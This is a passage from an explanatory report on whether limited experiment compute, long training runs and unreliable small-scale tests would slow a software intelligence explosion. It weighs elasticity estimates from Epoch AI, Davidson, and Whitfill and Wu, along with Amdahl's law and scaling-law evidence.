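The ceilings also depend on labour's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is a third instead of a half, the ceilings at ρ = −0.4 and ρ = −0.2 drop to about 2.8 and 7.6. These ceilings apply to effort, and the pace of progress can rise by less. If λ is 0.6, 32 times the effort makes progress only eight times as fast.

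Forethought asked researchers how much a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour would speed up progress, and their guesses ranged from 2 to 20 times. With equal weights and λ at 1, the low guess corresponds to a σ of about 0.5 and the high guess to about 0.93. At 0.5 the speed-up is already close to its ceiling, while at 0.93 the ceiling is too high to matter for a long time.

A low σ also changes what a software intelligence explosion requires. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for a laboratory whose AI systems can do everything its researchers do. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must exceed 2, because only half of the research inputs grow. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative,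 meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then cause an explosion by itself.

### A number from factories

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI argued that research needs both thinking and data from experiments, and that a software-driven acceleration would stop once compute ran short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ (the elasticity of substitution) for AI research, so it used US manufacturing as its reference class. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital there at 0.7. At that value, Epoch AI expected the acceleration to stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

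A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for σ, taken from the same economists' 2021 work, and notes that their estimates are for traditional capital, not AI. A σ of 0.5 would lower the ceiling to 2.

Manufacturing may be a poor reference class for AI research. An experiment produces information, so it doesn't have to be repeated once the answer is clear, whereas a manufacturer needs the press again for every panel it stamps. Epoch AI used manufacturing only as one example of the complementarities common elsewhere in the economy. It accepted that AI research might be an exception, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 or more, but thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected that.

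Optimists also borrow numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological research with a σ of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of US spending on research and development. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour then raises research effort about 126-fold, compared with less than fivefold using the factory figure for σ and equal weights.

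In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, σ describes how well AI can make up for the research tasks that people still do. The paper takes its σ of 0.61 from a model of automation across the whole economy, and allows anything from 0 to 0.83. In its simulations, knowing σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. But the simulations leave out experiment compute, so this result is no reason to dismiss the compute bottleneck.

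Epoch AI did have some evidence from AI itself. Among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both at three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that the two could be linked because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. However, AI also attracted much more money and talent over the same years, which could have driven both trends. Even if experiments did cause much of the progress, more thinking might still be able to replace the compute they used.

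### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson responds to Epoch AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought presents as a rough research note. He reports that economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. He thinks ρ for AI research is higher than most of these estimates.

One argument against relying on the estimates is that they come from small changes in the ratio of labour to capital. The ratio varies by a factor of about two in a typical study, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and economists use it largely because it is convenient. This is as good a reason to distrust a forecast with no ceiling as it is to distrust a precise ceiling of 5.7.

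Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that a sudden influx of workers is of limited use until somebody redesigns production around them. Factories may need years to do this. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research within days or weeks, after which σ could be close to 1. But finding out whether a new way of doing research works may itself take experiments.

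Davidson gives an extreme example, which he credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, of a laboratory with infinitely many automated researchers. They could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so thinking would entirely replace the compute used for experiments. Davidson offers this only as a point of principle. In practice, automated researchers run on chips, and simulating an experiment this way would use far more compute than running it.

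Most economic studies count workers without measuring their ability. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best. That exceeds the 5.7 ceiling without adding any researchers. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but ability might matter this much because better researchers choose better experiments. The formula leaves this out by treating every unit of compute as equally useful, regardless of who uses it.

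After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking, Davidson also considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. From this he concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Because he infers ρ from his judgement about the ceiling, the argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share that judgement. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

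He also argues that AI can improve by several routes, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. If large training experiments are too expensive, a laboratory could work on the software around its models or have models generate better training data. But the chosen route has to keep yielding gains for many doublings. Agents that optimise prompts or training settings seem to find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck, so a route that needs little compute may also stop yielding gains early.

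Davidson expects compute to make little difference in the early stages. Within his preferred range for ρ, he sees no big divergence until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests that the divergence starts sooner. A tenfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 2.8 at one end of his range and 3.2 at the other, but a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 10 and 32 respectively. Overall, he tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone will deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year.

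### Counting experiments instead of chips

Davidson's most important reply is Forethought's argument that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both the supply of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The ceiling then rises with A, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1.

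More thinking can't replace experiments if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has dropped. If those experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

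The number of researchers grew enormously in the same decade, so a sceptic can argue that the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments. This argument concedes that thinking can replace experiments to some extent, but any σ above zero allows that. The ceiling limits only how far the replacement can go.

Greenblatt has also argued against low values of σ more generally, using the history of compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, appeared in 2012. Over the next 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, but the labour in frontier AI research grew by only three or four. Compute per unit of labour therefore rose at least 10,000-fold. At ρ = −0.4, a 10,000-fold rise should have cut the ratio of compute spending to labour spending by a factor of about 40. Instead, companies have spent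 a growing share of their money on compute.

Greenblatt also imagines a company with OpenAI's chips but a much weaker staff, whose brains run at a tenth of human speed and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a uniformly excellent staff that thinks ten times faster than OpenAI's should progress perhaps ten times faster, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better thinking ran out at exactly the level of today's employees.

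Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple formula and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in that formula. He thought the argument was much weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has not risen by orders of magnitude and may have fallen, so the balance between the inputs has changed far less. This version also predicts higher spending on compute, because a company has to pay more each year to run the same number of ever-larger experiments.

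The slow-company example is harder to explain away. If frontier-size experiments were a strong complement to thinking, the company's staff would have more compute than they could use, so extra chips would be worth nothing. Davidson doubts this, because the staff could still set up automatic searches and run every test at full size. He considers the example strong but not decisive evidence against the frontier-experiments version.

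### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. For each, they estimated the average wage, the number of employees, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then measured how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages, mainly by comparing each laboratory with itself over time. This response equals σ if laboratories choose the cheapest mix of people and chips.

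One version of the analysis treats compute as the research input. The other uses the number of frontier-size experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used for training.

| Data used | σ, compute as the input | σ, frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
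| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors. With all observations, thinking and compute are strong substitutes in the compute version, so limited compute would not prevent an explosion. In the frontier-experiments version, σ is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments does not speed up progress.

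In a simplified example, the answer reverses if useful experiments must grow in step with a laboratory's largest training run. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratory responds by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. That large response to the price implies a σ of about 2.58. Now suppose the laboratory makes the same purchases, but its largest training run has also grown 380-fold and useful experiments must grow with it. Each researcher then has exactly as many experiments as before, although an experiment now costs 38 times as much relative to wages. The laboratory has not replaced any experiments with people despite the higher price, so σ is zero.

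Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the compute version. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed drastically. The data for the frontier-experiments version have a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year.

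This assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, so only the number of staff can vary, and the data cannot show a laboratory running fewer experiments as they became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The real ratio probably changes, as the Allen Institute's did between its earlier models and Olmo 3.

Other figures are unreliable too. The headcounts include employees who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. One reader of an early version calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 together at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. An error would affect σ only if its size changed over time.

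The method also assumes that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs. But a company may be unable to hire good researchers as fast as it wants, or may stockpile chips for later use. Its spending would then reflect these constraints and plans as well as how easily researchers can substitute for compute.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but the last row of the table is an exception. It treats better algorithms as making compute cheaper, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months. This lowers σ in the compute version from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, unlimited thinking could still raise effort more than 300-fold at a σ of 0.89, so crossing the threshold matters less in practice than it might seem. But even the better-measured version's result depends on how one defines the price of compute.

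Both economists later helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* takes a similar view. It treats the result as evidence that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and says that more data are needed to tell whether they do. The two numbers are too weak to answer that question and are best read as a measure of how much depends on it.

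### From thousands of people to millions of AI systems

Even a perfect estimate from these years would describe only human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. When the research workforce grows a thousandfold, small errors in σ become large errors in the forecast. For example, with equal weights, raising σ from 0.71 to 0.91 increases the gain in research effort from 4.9-fold to 18-fold.

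The extra labour would also be of a different kind. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as identical, so their σ describes what happens when a laboratory hires more people of the same ability. AI researchers might think faster or have better judgement than any person, and no laboratory could hire such researchers in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues argue that nobody knows the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments, because it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI differs from people. They would rather measure directly how much research output rises as AI becomes more capable.

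Unlike human researchers, AI researchers also use chips that could run experiments. When better algorithms let AI researchers run on fewer chips, a laboratory with a low σ should move the spare chips to experiments. This raises the ceiling, but only by a limited amount. If AI researchers start out using half of the research chips, moving nearly all of their chips to experiments can at most double the compute available for experiments.

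σ can also change over time. Thinking can replace many tests in kernel writing but perhaps few in reinforcement learning. If AI uses up the improvements that depend mostly on thinking, the remaining work will need more experiments, and σ for AI research as a whole will fall. An acceleration could then begin with σ above 1 and fade once σ drops below 1. Davidson's argument about alternative routes is a reason to doubt this decline, because a laboratory with abundant thinking will look for methods that make good use of it.

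AI might also get more out of each experiment. The frontier-experiments version includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor constant, in effect assuming that AI will extrapolate no better than people do. If AI researchers could learn the same things from tests a tenth as large as people need, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to 57 times today's research effort, even though thinking would substitute for experiments no more easily than labour does for machines in a factory.

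## Training-run length and waiting time for experiments

A laboratory that learns ten times as much from each experiment still has to wait for the result. Experiment compute determines how many tests a laboratory can run, but not how soon any one of them finishes. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. If each of the 70 runs still took three months, a researcher who needed the result of one run before starting the next would wait as long for it as OpenAI did.

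The data centre could also put all its chips on one training run. If the work divided perfectly among them, a run the size of GPT-4's would finish in about 1.3 days. Real training doesn't divide that well, so extra chips increase the number of experiments more reliably than they shorten each one.

### Faster researchers and more researchers

Parallel research labour grows when more researchers work at the same time, and serial research labour grows when each researcher gets through a chain of reasoning faster. A thousand copies of an AI can try a thousand approaches at once, but they can't start the tenth step of an argument before finishing the ninth.

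Forethought's simulations count extra copies and faster thinking separately. With 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, the extra copies alone speed up software progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. The 0.5 is the weight on labour as opposed to experiment compute, and the 0.6 is λ, which allows for duplicated work. Faster thinking causes no duplication, so it contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make progress 15 times faster. If the whole 900-fold increase in labour came from extra copies, progress would be 7.7 times faster, and if it all came from speed, 30 times faster.

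That formula has no term for waiting. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast could do 60 days' worth of today's thinking during a two-day test, but the test would still take two days.

### A 30-day cycle

Amdahl's law gives the gain when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = (t_work + t_wait) / (t_work/s + t_wait)

Here t_work is the time spent thinking and coding, t_wait is the time spent waiting for results, and s is how many times faster the work becomes. Suppose a research cycle lasts 30 days, with 20 days of work and 10 of waiting. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the work takes 2 days and the cycle takes 12, so research goes 2.5 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the cycle would still take 10 days, so research would go only 3 times as fast. The last two columns give the cycle time and the speed-up if the laboratory also halves the wait.

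| Speed of thinking | Cycle, 10-day wait | Speed-up | Cycle, 5-day wait | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 30 days | 1 | 25 days | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 20 days | 1.5 | 15 days | 2 |
| 10 times | 12 days | 2.5 | 7 days | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 10.2 days | 2.9 | 5.2 days | 5.8 |
| Infinitely fast | 10 days | 3 | 5 days | 6 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, making it infinitely fast saves only two more days, while halving the wait saves five.

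At 30 times today's thinking speed, this cycle would run 2.8 times as fast, about half the speed-up that Forethought's formula gives. The two methods agree only if waiting takes up about 15 percent of the cycle today. They differ partly because Forethought sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, which lets extra thinking make up for scarce experiments. Amdahl's law instead treats the number of cycles as fixed. If better judgement produced the same improvement in half as many cycles, a speed-up of 2.5 would become 5.

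Researchers can also work on other projects while they wait. Someone who starts a second project while the first one trains can finish a project every 20 days instead of every 30. If the same person thought ten times faster, they could finish one every two days by keeping six projects going at once. Each project would still take 12 days, so five projects that each build on the last would take 60 days.

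Filling the wait this way takes more chips. If a researcher finishes a project every 20 days and each project needs a ten-day test, an average of half a test is running at any moment. At one project every two days, the average is five. A laboratory that has a fixed stock of chips and keeps its fast researchers busy soon runs out of chips for their tests, so it goes from latency-bound to compute-bound.

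### Why a run takes so long

Pretraining is a long series of optimiser steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and adjust the model's parameters to predict it better. The next step starts from the new parameters, so it has to wait for the previous one to finish. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million takes a million steps. At five seconds each, the run lasts 58 days.

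With more chips, a developer can use larger batches and take fewer steps. This works well while batches are small, because the extra text gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change. Once the estimate is good, more text adds little. A common approximation is:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

The critical batch size depends on the model and the data, and it tends to grow during training. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of steps, while a run with batches four times as large needs 1.25 times the minimum. Using four times as many chips to process these larger batches would therefore shorten the run by only 37.5 percent and use 2.5 times as much compute. Enlarging the batch beyond the critical size could not shorten the run by more than half, however many chips were added.

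The developer can also divide each step among more chips, but Amdahl's law limits the speedup here too, because the chips have to exchange partial results and each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. Suppose a step takes two seconds of arithmetic and half a second of data movement that more chips can't shorten. Eight times as many chips cut the step from 2.5 seconds to 0.75, which makes it only 3.3 times faster.

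Large clusters also break down often. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook of Meta's OPT language model, whose developers couldn't keep 128 machines training for more than one or two days at a time. People had to find and repair many of the faults by hand. AI systems might do this in minutes, so some of the apparent waiting time is work that AI could speed up.

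### Waiting for the model to finish a task

Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because a model usually has to finish an attempt before it gets a score. Attempts take time because language models write one token after another and agents also have to wait for the programs they run. If an attempt lasts four hours and training needs 200 rounds, each using the latest version of the model, the run takes at least 33 days. More chips allow more attempts per round and may reduce the number of rounds, but they make each attempt only somewhat faster.

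Developers can avoid some of this delay by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model. The chips then stay in use while slow attempts finish. But an old attempt contains the old version's mistakes, so it becomes less useful as the model changes.

The delay would be much longer if developers trained models on whole research projects. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts by 18 AI models to find a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) for a small language model. The best attempt, by Fable 5, had closed about 41 percent of the gap to the human record after one day and 82 percent after 8.7 days. A developer who stopped every attempt after a day would get scores much sooner, but training would not reward the skills that produced the second half of the gain.

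Evaluation can also involve long waits. A model can answer thousands of short questions in parallel, and the checks after the Olmo 3 learning-rate test took only about 12 hours. But testing whether a model can carry out a week-long project requires letting it work for a week, or for as long as it needs.

People may also want time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson said human approval of decisions about ethics, safety and legality might be a bottleneck even if AI thinks 100 times as fast as people. Forethought's simulations don't include such pauses.

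### How long runs last

Few companies publish the length of their latest runs. GPT-4's run took 90 to 100 days, and the final Olmo 3 run took 56 days including post-training. Forethought estimated about three months for the best systems in 2025.

Developers have chosen to make training runs longer, accepting the extra wait because it gave them better models. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that training time grows 1.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

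There is a limit to how much waiting makes sense. Sevilla and colleagues consider a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. Starting later gives access to better technology but leaves less time to train. If technology improves at a continuous rate g per year, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T yields effective compute in proportion to:

e^(gS) × (T − S)

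The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the yearly growth rate. A longer run would achieve less than one that started later with better technology. With g at 0.28, the paper's figure for hardware progress, the best length is 3.6 years. It falls to 1.2 years when progress in algorithms is added, and to 6.5 months when growing budgets are added as well. If the developer can add new chips during the run, the last figure rises to 10.2 months.

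Epoch AI later updated the calculation with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, and got a run length of 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2). If the trend since 2020 continued, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated in 2026, the same formula gives 4.6 months.

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compares the theory with past training runs. The runs' lengths were consistent with all of the upper limits except the shortest, but the data did not support the theory's account of how researchers choose a length. The formula is therefore more useful as a rough guide to when a run becomes too long than for predicting how long companies will train.

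It also implies that in a software intelligence explosion, where chips stay fixed and only algorithms improve, the best run length is 1.44 times the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 30 days, a run should last no more than 43 days, and if it doubles every ten days, no more than about two weeks. Developers would have a strong reason to shorten their runs as progress sped up, if the training could be done that fast.

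New models already come out more often than every three months. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. But short gaps between releases don't prove that training runs are short, because a company can train several models at once or release improved versions of a base model it has already trained.

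Long runs haven't prevented pretraining from speeding up either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for how badly 13 of its models predict unseen code. The error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's stock of chips was growing over this period, so the figures don't show how fast progress would be with a fixed stock.

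### Retraining in Forethought's simulations

Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, which then takes months to train. They argue that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, runs take two months and algorithms become 30 times more efficient, so the developer could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a stronger model. If each run is shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero.

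In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much acceleration slows when developers use some of their software progress to shorten training. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the pace doubles only if training also takes half as long, so the developer needs a sixth doubling to halve training time. Acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters more in an extreme scenario where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, because it raises the doublings needed from one to two.

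Davidson also built a simple simulation that starts just after AI has taken over all AI research. The table gives the simulated time until software capability goes to infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 100 days | Retraining, first run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
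| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 percent longer in the simpler calculation. The estimates differ because the simulation starts with training runs that are still long even though software progress is already about ten times faster than today, while the simpler calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along. Retraining would therefore cause the most delay if automation came suddenly.

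Part of the delay in the simulation comes from lost research compute rather than waiting, because retraining takes up half the chips, and all of them would otherwise do research. The simulated model also trains continuously and keeps what it has learned, so the simulation understates the delay for a developer who has to start training from scratch.

In the later simulations by Davidson and Houlden, retraining hardly matters. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one is 56 percent without an adjustment for retraining time and 57 percent with it. For ten years of progress, the figures are 17 and 19 percent. The chances are slightly higher with the adjustment because it also lets training runs get longer again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler. The need to retrain wouldn't itself make an explosion more likely. The starting speed in both versions already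 allows for training time. Retraining has little effect mostly because the simulations assume that developers can always trade efficiency for speed.

That assumption depends on the kind of efficiency gain. If a model can learn the same things from a third of the text, the run needs a third as many steps of the same size and finishes in a third of the time on the same chips. If a smaller model becomes as good as a larger one, each step needs less arithmetic, but the time spent moving data between chips may not fall as much. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread training across enough chips.

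In Davidson's typical case, training runs would not have to become extremely short. The middle estimate is that software can improve by another 11 orders of magnitude, or about 37 doublings. If one in every six doublings is used to halve the length of a run, a 100-day run shrinks to about 1.6 days by the time software reaches its limit. A run of a million steps would then need to complete about seven steps a second, instead of one every 8.6 seconds. That would be very hard with today's methods, but methods that need fewer steps would make it easier.

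### Ways around the wait

In a 2023 talk, Davidson describes slow and costly experiments as the strongest objection to a rapid speed-up, though not a decisive one. Several of the possible workarounds are already in use.

The simplest way to shorten the wait for a training run's results is to train for less time. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer with a 90-day run can train the same model in 30 days, or use the full 90 days to train a model with three times the effective compute. The developer can also split the gain, for example with a 52-day run that has 1.7 times the effective compute, but can't get the full gain in both speed and effective compute.

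Shortening training runs matters less when algorithms are improving quickly. Davidson imagines that AI researchers have found enough improvements to raise efficiency 10,000-fold. Cutting a training run from three months to one would then give up a factor of three, but still deliver a 3,333-fold gain. When efficiency only triples each year, the same cut gives up a year of algorithmic progress. Short runs are therefore a good solution once an explosion is under way, but much less attractive at the start.

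Another option is to build on an existing model. For Olmo 3, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took nine, so a team that reused the base could produce a new version about six times as often. But a new network design usually can't reuse the parameters of an old one, and it's hard to make a base model trained on poor data equivalent to one trained on better data. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may find new ways of modifying parts of existing systems, which would make this option more powerful.

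Post-training can improve models substantially. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also describes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that Anthropic considers reinforcement learning a serious alternative.

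Davidson points out that fine-tuning often uses less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, and that better prompts and tools may need no training. These figures date from 2023, before companies used reinforcement learning at its current scale. If post-training relies on tasks that take hours or days, researchers will again face the long waits that post-training was meant to avoid. Davidson and Houlden also suspect that returns to post-training fall steeply while the base model stays the same.

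Early stopping saves less waiting time than compute. An AI that watches an experiment constantly can end it as soon as the answer is clear, and can spot a bug on the first day instead of the last. This saves a lot of time on failures. But if a team stops 12 of 16 runs after a quarter of their length, the best of the other four still takes the full time, so the team frees chips for other tests but doesn't get the finished model any sooner.

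A laboratory can also run many branches at once instead of waiting to see which choice is best. Suppose a training recipe involves six yes-or-no choices, and the best answer to each depends on the earlier ones. Testing them in order takes six rounds of two runs, or 12 runs. Testing every combination takes one round, but 64 runs. The Atlanta data centre could do that many GPT-4-sized runs in the time the original GPT-4 run took. Testing every combination of ten choices would take 1,024 runs, and 20 choices would take more than a million. Running branches in parallel can remove a few rounds of waiting, but the number of runs soon exceeds what a fixed stock of chips can handle.

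If each experiment scales well across chips, a laboratory that is short of time may do better to run fewer at once. Ten experiments of equal size that each use a tenth of the chips all finish together. If the laboratory instead runs them one at a time on all its chips, the last finishes at the same time as before, but the first finishes in a tenth of the time, and its result can improve the other nine.

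### From proof checks to clinical trials

Waiting times in AI research cover most of the range between those in mathematics and those in experimental science. The table gives typical times for one test, excluding preparation.

| Test | Typical wait | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof in Lean | Seconds to minutes | Computer speed |
| Testing a piece of software | Seconds to hours | Computer speed |
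| Small AI training test | Hours to days | Number of steps and available chips |
| Frontier pretraining run | Two to three months or more | Number of steps, data movement and available chips |
| Crop trial | One growing season | Plant growth and weather |
| Late-stage clinical trial | One to several years | Recruiting patients and the course of the disease |

Checking a kernel takes about as long as any other software test, while a frontier training run takes about as long as growing a field of wheat. Plant breeders can get an extra season by using greenhouses or fields in another hemisphere, but they still have to wait for the plants to grow. AI developers can shorten the training run itself with a better algorithm, which is also what their research is meant to produce. The comparison with experimental science therefore fits the length of today's largest runs fairly well, but it is a poor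 guide to how long runs will take if algorithms improve a thousandfold.

For most decisions, the wait depends on whether a small test is informative enough to replace a large one. A laboratory that can settle each question with a two-day test can run about 180 rounds in sequence each year, compared with four if every question needs a three-month run.

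## Whether small experiments predict large models

A fixed stock of chips supports far more research if ideas that work in a small model also work in a large one. With the extrapolation factor that Whitfill and Wu use, a laboratory that could reliably test ideas at a thousandth of frontier size would be able to run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

A proof needs no extrapolation, because a proved lemma holds in every later argument that uses it. Checking examples is less safe, even in mathematics. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit have an odd number of prime factors. This is true for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 but fails at 906,150,257.

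AI researchers can train the same design at ten sizes and see whether an improvement grows, shrinks or stays the same. Medical researchers have a harder problem. Treatments that cure mice often fail in people, who differ from mice in much more than size, and researchers can't test a series of animals that are gradually more like people.

### How scaling laws work

A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a series. A common form is:

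loss = E + k / C^α

Here C is training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate k and α from small runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

If two methods have the same scaling exponent α, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute at every size, so a small test is enough to choose between them. If their exponents differ, the better method can depend on the scale. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency rises 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. It overtakes the old method at about 50 times the size of the test, and at a million times the size it is nearly six times as efficient. A laboratory that ran only the small test would have rejected it. Runs at 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 of full size could reveal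 the trend and would together use about 1.4 percent of the full run's compute.

Trends from small runs can also be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to work out how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. Under their rule, a developer with 1,000 times the compute should train a model about 155 times larger on only 6.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by the same factor, about 32 in this case. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the earlier error to the small size of the models, a failure to count some of their parameters, and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training. The two rules gave similar results in the range Kaplan's team had tested, but at the scale of leading models in 2023, the old rule would have required 3.7 times as much compute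 to reach the same loss.

Some changes that help small models even hurt large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which filtering the training data helped small runs, but with enough compute, not filtering at all worked best. One possible reason is that a strict filter leaves too little text for a large run. Reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, since a useful method can look worthless in a model too weak to learn from it.

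### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023. They first ran ablations on a small transformer, changing one component at a time, such as the activation function or the optimiser, and measuring how much less compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The product of all the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer itself, implied a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Testing changes separately can therefore overstate progress even when model size stays the same.

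Adding estimates from other research for data, tokenisers (which split text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) brought the total to only about 76-fold. Earlier work had estimated 22,000-fold for the same years.

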